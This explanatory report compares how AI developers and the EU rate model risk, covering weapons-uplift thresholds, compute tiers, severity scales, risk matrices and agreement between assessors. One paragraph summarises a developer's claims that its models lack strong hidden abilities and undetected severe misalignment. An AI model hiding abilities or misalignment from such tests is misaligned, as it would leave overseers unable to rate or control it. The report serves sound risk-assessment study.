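| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help leads to | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated |
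| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | New weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | Recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full production of a regulated or new one | None stated |
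| Google DeepMind, critical level | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | The company's reference scenarios |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower levels look alike, but a model could reach one and not the other. Suppose a model helped a biology graduate make a known toxin that could kill a few people. It would fit the wording of OpenAI's High level but would probably stay below Anthropic's threshold, which requires the potential for catastrophe.

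OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper levels differ more. A model might help a leading virologist design a new pathogen but be unable to do the virologist's job. OpenAI could rate that model Critical, because an expert used it to create a new threat. Anthropic would place it below the novel weapons threshold, because a team would still need the virologist.

Google's wording includes expected harm, which depends on likelihood. A model that gives a little help to thousands of people could therefore cross the threshold before one that gives a lot of help to three. This wording comes closer to measuring risk, but no laboratory test can show how many people will misuse a model. Because companies word their thresholds so differently, knowing that one company rated a model "below the threshold" is little help in predicting how a competitor would rate it.

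The evidence for these ratings comes mostly from tests using biology questions and tasks, some with human participants. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed the non-novel weapons threshold because it gave specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic responded with filters that block dangerous answers, controls on who can bypass them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model. It described the remaining catastrophic risk as very low but not negligible. MCNAIR reports that Anthropic concluded the later Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the novel weapons threshold.

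A correct rating doesn't guarantee that the safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's models were officially subject to the safeguards but the filters did not cover those contractor chats.

### Training compute and the EU's tiers

EU law starts with a much simpler measurement, the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion) calculations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying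 systemic risk.

Training compute, the total number of calculations, is easy to check because it follows from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which averages 4 × 10^14 calculations a second:

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 calculations a second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The company can calculate this number before training starts, and a regulator can compare it with electricity bills and chip purchases. The calculation doesn't require anyone to agree on what counts as a catastrophe or guess what a criminal might do. The number also can't change with the wording of a prompt or the skill of a tester, as capability results can.

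Training compute is a weak measure of harm, though. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10^25 calculations today will need only about 3.3 × 10^24 next year, so it will fall below the threshold with the same abilities. A small model trained only on biological data may contain more information about viruses than a chatbot trained with a hundred times the compute. Developers can also improve a model without further training by giving it better tools or more time to reason. Compute doesn't reflect safety filters either, so a well-protected model and an unprotected copy of it get the same rating. Compute is more useful for initially picking out the few models that deserve closer study than for rating the danger they pose.

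The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, covers the closer study. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each of these, a signatory must define systemic risk tiers in measurable terms and say which level of risk it would accept. The tiers must refer to a model's capabilities, and can also refer to its tendencies and to estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

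Each company sets its own tiers, so the Code doesn't make ratings comparable between companies. It does fill some gaps in the voluntary policies. A signatory needs tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation even if its own policy has none. The rule about an unreached tier would also require OpenAI to define a tier above Critical for cyberattacks, now that Astra has reached Critical, the framework's top level.

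Companies may end up with two sets of ratings for one model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian rules, uses the legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework doesn't. The two also define the worst harms differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the first framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet the first framework's definition but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's.

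### From capability to risk

Compute is evidence about capability, and capability is evidence about risk. To get from a test result to a catastrophe, several things have to be true. For a biological weapon, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The model performs well on tests of relevant knowledge and skills.
2. That performance carries over to real work in a laboratory.
3. Someone who wants to cause mass harm tries to use the model.
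4. That person gets past the filters, or steals the model.
5. The model's help makes the difference between failure and success.
6. Suppliers, police and public health services fail to stop the attack or contain it.
7. The result is a catastrophe.

Capability evaluations address the first step and, less directly, the second and fifth. A threshold may specify a type of attacker or a result, but a model can cross it even if no one has estimated how many such attackers exist or how good the defences are.

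Invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose 20 people a year try to misuse a model, 1 in 10 gets past the filters, 1 in 50 of those succeeds in making a weapon only because of the model's help, and the authorities stop half of the attacks:

20 × 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years

If worse filters let half of the people through, the answer is one attack every 10 years. The model has the same abilities and crosses the same threshold in both cases.

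Defenders can also use some of these abilities, such as Astra's ability to find flaws in browsers, and OpenAI plans to widen access for defensive work. A more capable model could lower the risk if software makers fix flaws before attackers find them, but it will raise the risk if they are slow. OpenAI's threshold requires success against well-defended targets, so it accounts for defences better than a test on toy programs would, but it can't show whether attackers or defenders will use the model faster.

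Developers still have a good reason to use capability thresholds. They can test abilities before release, whereas the first solid evidence about attackers might be an attack. A threshold can also trigger precautions while the later steps toward harm are uncertain, as OpenAI's did when the company couldn't rule out the Critical level. But a threshold alone doesn't establish that a model above it will cause a disaster or that one below it is safe.

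Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to supply the missing steps. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings bases its argument on eight claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment which tests have missed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic considers more plausible. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February. A reader who disagrees can say which claim is wrong, which a threshold alone doesn't allow. The seventh claim is that Anthropic has considered the right threats. If it has overlooked a serious one, the rating could be too low even if the other claims are all true.

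## How are severity and likelihood turned into a rating?

Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment combines judgments of how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. Readers can't tell from the word alone how the company weighed a terrible outcome against a small chance of it. Any risk rating depends on a scale for severity, an estimate of likelihood and a rule for combining them, and the choices made in each can change the result.

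### Severity scales

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers 1,600 reported AI accidents and cases of misuse, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the severity of the harm as negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes 13 kinds of harm, and each incident gets a separate rating for each one. Ten come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University: physical harm; financial loss; damage to property, infrastructure or the environment; toxic or malicious content; differential treatment (discrimination between groups); and harm to privacy, democratic norms, and human or civil rights. The tracker's team added psychological harm,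 epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to tell what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adapted the ten-category scale for a survey of 272 AI experts. The table gives the adapted wording, slightly shortened, for two of the five levels and six of the ten kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Substantial (level 3) | Severe (level 4) |
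|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1 to 99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million |
| Financial | $1 million to $100 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Differential treatment | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| Human and civil rights | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations to near-total suppression, affecting hundreds of thousands or millions |
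| Democratic norms | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions | Institutional breakdown and authoritarian takeover |
| Privacy | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Breach affecting more than 1 million, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |

The CV-ranking tool, which wrongly rejects about 2,000 people a year because of a disability, is hard to place on this scale. Under human and civil rights, "severe restrictions" affecting thousands of people are minor (level 2), while "major" violations affecting thousands are substantial (level 3). Since both levels refer to thousands of people, the assessor has to decide whether losing a fair chance at a job is a severe restriction or a major violation, and the wording doesn't make clear which it is.

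The levels for physical harm are easier to apply, but they are very wide. An accident that kills 100 people and one that kills 900,000 both count as severe.

Severe financial losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but the six experts who tried out the survey found that too low compared with the other severity levels. The team raised the threshold and accepted the gap because a sixth level would have made the survey harder to answer.

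### Money, lives and rights

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tracker's scale, whose levels are meant to compare harms within one category, such as one financial loss with another. The paper does not claim that a level means the same thing for every kind of harm.

In the survey's version, level 3 starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, and level 5 starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. If the levels were equivalent across categories, one death would count as much as a loss of $1 million at level 3 but only $100,000 at level 5. With the original level 5 threshold of $10 billion, the level 5 figure would have been $10,000.

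Assessors still have to make such comparisons. MIT FutureTech, which published the survey's results online, reports that experts had to use the highest level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. An expert who put a risk at level 4 for privacy and level 3 for deaths, for example, would have to treat the privacy harm as worse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which shares level 5 with a million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

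A common unit would solve this, and the usual candidate is money. Gasiola and colleagues find that money works reasonably well for the right to property or the right to run a business, because lost goods and lost sales have prices, though a house may be worth more to its owner than to a buyer. Money doesn't suit freedom of expression, democracy or the rule of law. Nobody buys or sells the right to criticise a government, for example, so it has no price. When the European Commission assessed the likely impact of the AI Act, it concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money.

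Courts do sometimes put a price on a violated right. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission itself to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Suppose a data breach affected a million people and a court awarded each of them the same amount:

€400 × 1,000,000 = €400 million

The same harm is rated severe as a financial loss but only substantial as a privacy breach affecting up to a million people. Damages also compensate individuals, so they don't measure what a society loses when people become afraid to speak.

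### Ranks without distances

Another solution is to rank harms without putting a value on them. A scale that does this is called ordinal. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, because they show who came second but not how many seconds behind the winner they finished.

*AI Harmonics* makes the case for ordinal severity scales. People may agree that bodily harm is worse than a financial loss, and that a financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience, but disagree about how much worse. Numerical severity scores for AI incidents are often arbitrary or inconsistent, partly because raters disagree. An ordinal scale asks less of them. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the severities of the levels, it requires only that

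s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ s₃ ≤ ...

and doesn't assume that the step from s₁ to s₂ is as big as the step from s₂ to s₃.

Most arithmetic is invalid on ordinal scales. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses the classic distinctions between types of scale to explain why. Ordinal scales allow only comparisons such as "worse than". Temperatures in degrees Celsius can also be subtracted, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as big as the step from 20 to 30. Statements like "twice as much" are meaningful only for quantities with a true zero, such as weights, sums of money and probabilities.

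Even an average severity score can hide differences in the chance of catastrophic harm. In the expert survey, respondents divided 100 points among the five severity levels for each of 24 AI risks, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics", the pressure on developers to race each other, both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. But respondents gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and competitive dynamics 16.6%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference may not be real, but the mean would hide even a real one. It treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor, which for physical harm means the step from a minor injury to a serious one.

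*AI Harmonics* has its own score, AIH, meant to avoid this problem. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the harm falls at the upper ranks. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applies it to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker and scores direct, indirect and inferred harm separately. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest, at 0.36, and environmental damage lowest, at 0.25.

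The score is the area under a curve, and the curve rises by the same height at every rank. The area therefore simplifies to:

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of ranks

The AIH score therefore still treats the steps between severity levels as equal. Suppose 100 incidents are all at level 3 of a five-level scale, and another 100 are split evenly between levels 1 and 5. Both groups have an average rank of 3 and an AIH of 0.5, although the second includes 50 catastrophes. The score can show which kinds of harm tend to get higher ratings, but not how much worse those harms are.

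The same difficulty comes up when one incident causes several kinds of harm. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), which rates medical chatbots' answers to patients, scores each answer by its most severe problem instead of adding up the scores of all its problems. On its scale, telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5 and suggesting an over-the-counter saline rinse scores 1. If the scores were added, five trivial problems would count as much as one potentially fatal instruction.

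Using the maximum has the opposite fault, because moderate harms never add up. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One rule requires harm at level 4 or above in at least one category. A wave of sexual deepfakes and a case of widespread psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 in several categories but 4 in none, even though regulators treated both as severe. The medical study partly avoids this by also reporting how many kinds of problem each answer contains.

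### Three ways to combine them

Where severity does have a unit, the standard way to combine it with likelihood is to calculate the expected harm:

Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

E is a possible event, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. The assessor multiplies probability by severity for each event, then adds up the results (Σ).

For example, suppose an AI system that approves payments has a 50% chance each year of a small failure that costs €20,000, and a 1% chance of a large one that costs €2 million:

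0.5 × €20,000 + 0.01 × €2,000,000 = €10,000 + €20,000 = €30,000 a year

Two thirds of the expected harm comes from a failure that will probably not happen in any given year. An assessor who considered only the most likely failure would miss that harm.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues show that multiplying the two to get expected harm is only one possible reading. Under that reading, a system that could cause extreme harm can look like a minimal risk if the harm is improbable enough.

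A regulator could instead start with severity. Under what Gasiola and colleagues call a severity-first approach, it sets a threshold for severity and estimates probabilities only for the systems above it. A probability-first approach starts with a threshold for probability. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a regulator considers three rules for deciding which systems are high-risk:

- **Expected harm:** the expected loss is more than €10,000 a year.
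- **Severity-first:** one failure could cost at least €1 million, unless its probability is below 0.1% a year.
- **Probability-first:** the probability of a failure is at least 10% a year, unless it would cost less than €1,000.

| System | Probability per year | Loss | Expected loss | Expected harm | Severity-first | Probability-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | €2,000,000 | €4,000 | Not high | **High** | Not high |
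| B | 50% | €5,000 | €2,500 | Not high | Not high | **High** |
| C | 5% | €400,000 | €20,000 | **High** | Not high | Not high |
| D | 20% | €3,000,000 | €600,000 | **High** | **High** | **High** |

The rules agree only about D. Each of the other systems is high-risk under exactly one rule, although all the figures are certain and nobody has made a mistake. Moving the thresholds would change which systems the rules disagree about, but some disagreement would remain.

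A severity-first rule saves money, since estimating a probability can require expensive tests or a search through billions of records. It also protects against rare disasters like A, but it ignores C, which costs five times as much as A in an average year. A probability-first rule suits frequent failures that a regulator can count, but it misses A until the disaster happens.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly puts severity first. The Act bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, because of how badly it interferes with people's rights, and no one has to show that harm is likely. Similarly, the high-risk uses listed in Annex III can have severe effects on people, and likelihood matters only afterwards, through the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

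The argument applies better to the bans and the list than to the exemption, because the Commission doesn't accept a low probability of harm as a reason to exempt a system.

According to Gasiola and colleagues, legislators weighed the benefits of a system's purpose and the cost of regulation to companies and authorities, as well as severity and probability. The right tier is then the lowest one that keeps the remaining risk acceptable. This raises the problem of units again, since someone has to compare a loss of privacy with a company's legal bills.

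AI developers' safety policies also consider severity first. OpenAI, for example, decided which harms were bad enough to track, such as attacks that kill thousands of people, and then looked for models that could contribute to them. A model that caused frequent small losses would not reach any of OpenAI's thresholds.

### Which event?

All these rules use the probability of an event, so the event has to be defined. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, that it will rain for 40% of the day, or that it will rain over 40% of the area. On the second and third readings, it is almost certain to rain somewhere that day.

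The CV-ranking tool handles 2 million applications a year and wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 because of a disability. Suppose that 1 in 10 applicants has a disability that the tool handles badly, and that its errors are independent of each other. All of the following figures then describe the same tool:

| Event | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| The tool wrongly rejects a given application | 0.1% |
| It wrongly rejects a given application from someone in the affected group | 1% |
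| Someone in that group who sends 50 applications is wrongly rejected at least once | 39% |
| The tool wrongly rejects at least one application on an average day | 99.6% |
| It wrongly rejects at least one application in a year | Practically 100% |

The daily figure comes from the chance that every application that day escapes the error. Two million applications a year is about 5,479 a day:

1 − 0.999^5,479 = 0.996

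The error rate across all applicants does not show how the harm is spread. People in the affected group face ten times the average risk of this error, while most applicants face none. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates for several definitions of the event, which would also make it harder for a company to pick whichever definition suits it.

Severity has to refer to the same event as likelihood. If the event is one application, the harm is one lost chance at a job. If the event is a year of use, the harm is about 2,000 lost chances. The expected harm is then the same either way:

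Per application: 2,000,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 2,000 lost chances

Per year: 1 × 2,000 = 2,000 lost chances

The first line gives the right answer only because it multiplies by the number of applications. Someone who skips that step and rates a single application as "unlikely" and "minor" is rating the risk to one applicant instead of the risk from the tool.

Engineers have made the same mistake with fuel leaks. Krisper retells an example that applies a US military safety standard to two leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both count as frequent. The small spill has negligible severity, so it gets a medium rating, while the larger one gets a high rating. But the small leak adds up:

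1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds a week

The leak with the lower rating loses more than five times as much fuel.

### Risk matrices

The military standard uses a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The assessor picks a band for each, and the cell where they meet gives the rating. The cells are often coloured from green to red. Organisations use risk matrices to assess risks as different as those of road building and terrorism.

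Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics and found that they can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. This can happen even if the bands have exact limits and the assessor knows all the numbers. Suppose a matrix divides likelihood at 10% and has a severity band for losses from €10,000 to €100,000. An assessor uses it to rate two AI systems:

System 1: 9% × €90,000 = €8,100 expected loss

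System 2: 11% × €11,000 = €1,210 expected loss

Both losses are in the same severity band. System 2 gets the higher rating because its likelihood is above the 10% line and System 1's is below it, even though System 1's expected loss is almost seven times as large. An organisation that addressed its highest-rated risks first would spend its money on System 2 before System 1.

The reversal happens because each cell covers a wide range of risks. In this severity band, systems just below and just above the 10% line can both have an expected loss anywhere from about €1,000 to €10,000. Narrower bands would reduce the overlap, but some will remain as long as a band contains more than one value.

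Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. In many of the other pairs, both hazards get the same rating even though their risks are very different.

The worst case is when likelihood and severity move in opposite directions, so that the most harmful events are the least likely. A matrix can then do worse than guessing. Take a simple grid that divides likelihood at 50% and losses at €50,000. A risk is low if both values are below the line and medium if one of them is above it. Now consider three risks:

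| Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €35,000 | €14,000 | Low |
| 70% | €5,000 | €3,500 | Medium |
| 10% | €65,000 | €6,500 | Medium |

The largest risk is the only one rated low, so anyone who uses this matrix to compare it with either of the others will rank the two incorrectly. Choosing at random would be more accurate, because it would be right half the time.

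In explaining Cox's results, the management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is common because many situations mix frequent small problems with rare large ones. In AI, for example, chatbots often make small factual errors, while the disasters that developers' safety policies cover have not happened yet.

An assessor using a matrix must also choose one severity band for an event that could have several outcomes. The shop's chatbot might tell a customer to mix two products that together give off a toxic gas. Suppose 95% of people who breathe the gas only cough, which is negligible on the MIT scale, and 5% die, which is substantial. An assessor who rates the most likely outcome will choose level 1, and one who rates the worst will choose level 3. Cox concludes that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that two users can therefore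 give the same risk opposite ratings.

In practice, many matrices are internally inconsistent. The Journal of Petroleum Technology describes a review of matrices published in the oil industry, most of which had illogical colours. Some red cells, which mark unacceptable risks, stood for smaller risks than some yellow cells, which mark risks that only need watching.

### Multiplying the scores

Many organisations number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the severity number by the likelihood number to get a risk score. The numbers only give the order of the bands, so the score is not a measure of expected harm, although the calculation looks like the formula for it. Krisper points out that few people would try to multiply "high" by "moderate", but multiplying seems reasonable once numbers replace the words.

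When a rating is calculated by multiplying likelihood by severity, the result depends on which numbers are used to label the levels. On a scale of 1 to 5, an AI system that could cause a catastrophe but is very unlikely to has a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5, so it scores 5. Another system that is unlikely to cause a medium harm has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3, so it scores 6. Labels that double at each level (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) are equally valid because they keep the levels in the same order, but with them the first system scores 16 and the second scores 8, which reverses their ranking.

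| System | Score with labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Score with labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely catastrophe | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 16 = 16 |
| Unlikely medium harm | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The medium harm is the bigger risk under the first set of labels, but under the second the catastrophe is twice as big a risk as the medium harm. The facts about both systems are the same in each case, and an ordinal scale provides no basis for choosing between the two sets of labels.

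Adding ordinal scores has the same weakness, and it can be expensive. Krisper describes the safety standard for car electronics, in which engineers rank each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it. The sum of the ranks determines how strict the development process must be. The standard separates situations that occur a few times a year from those that occur once a month or more, so it is unclear where a situation that occurs six times a year belongs. Lowering one borderline rank can move a component from the strictest class to the next, which halves the development effort.

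Canada's questionnaire for government AI also adds up points. Its designers chose the weights, so the total reflects their view of what matters. But nothing shows that four points for the type of data a system uses represent as much risk as four points for its effect on people's lives.

Arithmetic with ranks can work if the bands follow a regular pattern. For example, if each band of likelihood and severity starts at ten times the value of the one before, adding the two ranks gives a rough measure of the expected loss, because each step up in rank multiplies the loss by ten. The financial levels in the expert survey come close to a regular pattern, since most of them cover a hundredfold range. The levels for discrimination and democracy have no numbers, so the method doesn't work for them.

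### When a matrix is good enough

Krisper would abandon matrices. Assessors would instead estimate a range for each quantity, and a computer would run thousands of simulations to show how likely losses of different sizes are. The argument for this is strong for harms that can be measured in a unit, because an assessor who puts a likelihood in the band below 10% has already made a numerical estimate, and the matrix discards most of it. The argument is much weaker for harms to rights, because a simulation would need a price for each violation, and the precise result would hide that someone made the price up.

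Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, defends matrices. He accepts that they can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands, but values them because they get people talking, bring some consistency and let a workshop quickly agree on its highest priorities. In a reply to Cox, he argues that the faults come from bad design, and that the consequences in Cox's example are poorly defined. Better definitions would help two assessors choose the same band, but would not prevent the reversal between Systems 1 and 2, because their bands already had exact limits.

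The defence holds when a matrix is only a cheap first sort. Suppose a hospital group has 200 AI tools and wants to know which ones to examine first. It uses the 10% line for likelihood and three bands for losses: below €10,000, from €10,000 to €100,000, and above €100,000. The extreme corners of this grid are safe to compare:

Lowest corner: less than 10% × less than €10,000 = less than €1,000

Highest corner: more than 10% × more than €100,000 = more than €10,000

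Any risk in the highest corner is at least ten times as large as any risk in the lowest, so the matrix can't rank them in the wrong order. Cox calls this property weak consistency. The hospital group can start work on the tools in the highest corner and leave those in the lowest until later. It needs actual estimates for the tools in between, because the matrix can rank those in the wrong order.

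Combining severity and likelihood into a rating only works if the bands for each have numerical limits, both refer to the same event, and severity includes the loss to everyone the tool could affect. Otherwise, a tool that seems harmless for one patient could get the lowest rating despite harming thousands.

Checking the ratings later against what happened also helps. Taggart (2025), at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, developed a way to do this for weather warnings. Forecasters give a probability for each level of severity, the matrix turns these into a warning level, and a scoring formula measures how well the forecasts and warnings matched the weather. Meteorologists can compare forecasts with new weather every day. A hospital group could do something similar for billing errors, which are frequent and have a cost in euros. Developers have no comparable record for AI-assisted biological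 attacks.

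## Do different assessors reach the same rating?

Companies classify their own systems under the AI Act, and Canadian officials score theirs with a questionnaire, so under each scheme many people apply the same wording independently. If two of them would put the same hiring tool in different tiers, job applicants' protection depends on who rated the tool. Researchers test for such disagreement by giving several assessors the same cases and comparing their answers.

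### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two assessors give the same answer. It can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two assessors sort 100 AI systems into "high-risk" and "not high-risk" without opening the files, and each picks 5 at random as high-risk. They will still agree on about 90 of the 100:

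0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, a common corrected measure, compares how far the assessors beat chance with how far they could have beaten it:

Alpha = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative alpha means the assessors disagree more than they would by chance. Krippendorff considers values above 0.8 satisfactory and values from 0.67 to 0.8 enough for only tentative conclusions.

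The correction can be drastic. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts about 37 legal requirements that software had drafted for two AI systems. One question was whether each requirement was specific to its system. The experts answered yes 175 times and no 9 times, and pairs of experts agreed 92% of the time. But two answers drawn at random from that pool would agree about 90.6% of the time:

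(0.92 − 0.906) ÷ (1 − 0.906) = 0.15

Nearly every answer was yes, so the data can't show whether the experts would recognise the same bad requirement if they saw one. The low alpha therefore doesn't mean they were careless.

For numerical scales, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, as opposed to differences between assessors and random error. Suppose one assessor scores the severity of three chatbot answers as 1, 2 and 3, and a colleague scores the same answers as 3, 4 and 5. They rank the answers identically, but the colleague is always two points higher. The variance between the answers is 1 and the variance between the assessors is 2:

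ICC = 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.33

Some versions of the statistic ignore a constant gap like this one. The gap matters for risk ratings, because a threshold of 4 would flag two of the answers if the colleague scored them and none otherwise. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

### Sorting systems into the AI Act's tiers

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) tested whether people classifying AI systems under a draft of the Act agreed with each other and chose the correct tier. They recruited 16 people who work with AI, seven of whom had a legal background. Each person classified four systems using the text of the draft and four using a decision tree, a chart of up to 12 questions that leads to a tier.

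Four of the eight systems were obvious cases mentioned in the draft, such as a spam filter. The other four were borderline cases from the research literature. One of these was a device that measures a truck driver's tiredness and plays a sound to keep the driver going longer.

Participants put the obvious systems in the right tier 21 times out of 32 using the text alone and 23 times using the tree, a difference that could be luck. Random guessing among the four tiers would get about 8 right, so the participants clearly had some understanding, but they still got about a third of the easy cases wrong.

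| Participants | Accuracy, obvious cases (text → tree) | Alpha, obvious cases (text → tree) | Alpha, borderline cases (text → tree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 71% → 79% | 0.51 → 0.43 | 0.20 → 0.12 |
| Other backgrounds | 61% → 67% | 0.27 → 0.45 | 0.16 → −0.03 |
| All | 66% → 72% | 0.32 → 0.44 | 0.23 → 0.09 |

By Krippendorff's standard, every alpha in the table is too low even for tentative conclusions. On the borderline cases, where people most need help, agreement was lower with the tree than without it.

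The tree's first question, whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights or EU values, probably explains some of this, because people with different backgrounds judge it differently. *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (Hanif, 2023), the thesis behind the study, reports that one lawyer answered yes for the spam filter because it might pose a data protection risk. The lawyer reached the lowest tier only after working through all the remaining questions. Some participants with a background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited.

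The most worrying errors concerned a system that recognises patients' emotions, which the researchers counted as an obvious high-risk case. Four of the eight people who used the text rated it high-risk, as did only three of the eight who used the tree. Nearly half of the tree's users thought the system would do no significant harm and rated it limited-risk. In practice, this underclassification would have replaced all the high-risk duties with a notice to the patient.

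The final Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, so an assessor who checks the list doesn't have to judge how harmful it is. The results may therefore overstate how much assessors would disagree today. The sample of 16 participants and eight systems was also too small for a precise error rate.

Hanif and colleagues gave people short descriptions of unfamiliar systems, and several participants complained that they had to guess at details. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied 78 employees of one large industrial company who used an online questionnaire based on the final Act to classify AI systems, including ones they worked on. The researchers watched 11 of the employees. Ten of the 11 later answered a survey, and five of them felt confident using the questionnaire on their own.

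Of the 67 people who used the tool unobserved, 21 had trouble with particular questions. Nine named the question about whether another EU product law requires an independent check. To answer it, an engineer may need to know the scope and procedures of about 20 laws. In the observed sessions, several people misread the questions about banned practices because they thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for.

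These figures measure difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. The study had no correct answers to check responses against, and its participants assessed different systems, so it can't show whether two of them would have agreed about the same one. Difficulty with a question also doesn't reliably indicate error. An engineer who knows the term "safety component" from machinery law, which defines it differently, could find the AI Act's question easy but answer it incorrectly.

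The November 2026 study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues comes closer to testing agreement directly under the current law. Five experts read the documentation of two real open-source systems and gave their own view of each system's risk tier. One system ranks CVs, much like the hypothetical hiring tool, and all five rated it high-risk. The other outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three experts rated it high-risk, one rated it prohibited and one couldn't tell.

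All five experts agreed about the hiring tool, but only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed about the imaging tool. The difference probably comes from the Act's wording. The Act explicitly names the ranking of job applicants, while the imaging tool's tier depends on whether predicting body statistics counts as biometric categorisation, which the Act bans in some forms and treats as high-risk in others. Two experts said the documentation alone did not settle this.

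The researchers picked the imaging tool because its classification was open to dispute, so this case can't show how often experts disagree about ordinary systems. None of the five is described as a lawyer, and they had seen the tier the researchers' software proposed, which may have nudged them towards it.

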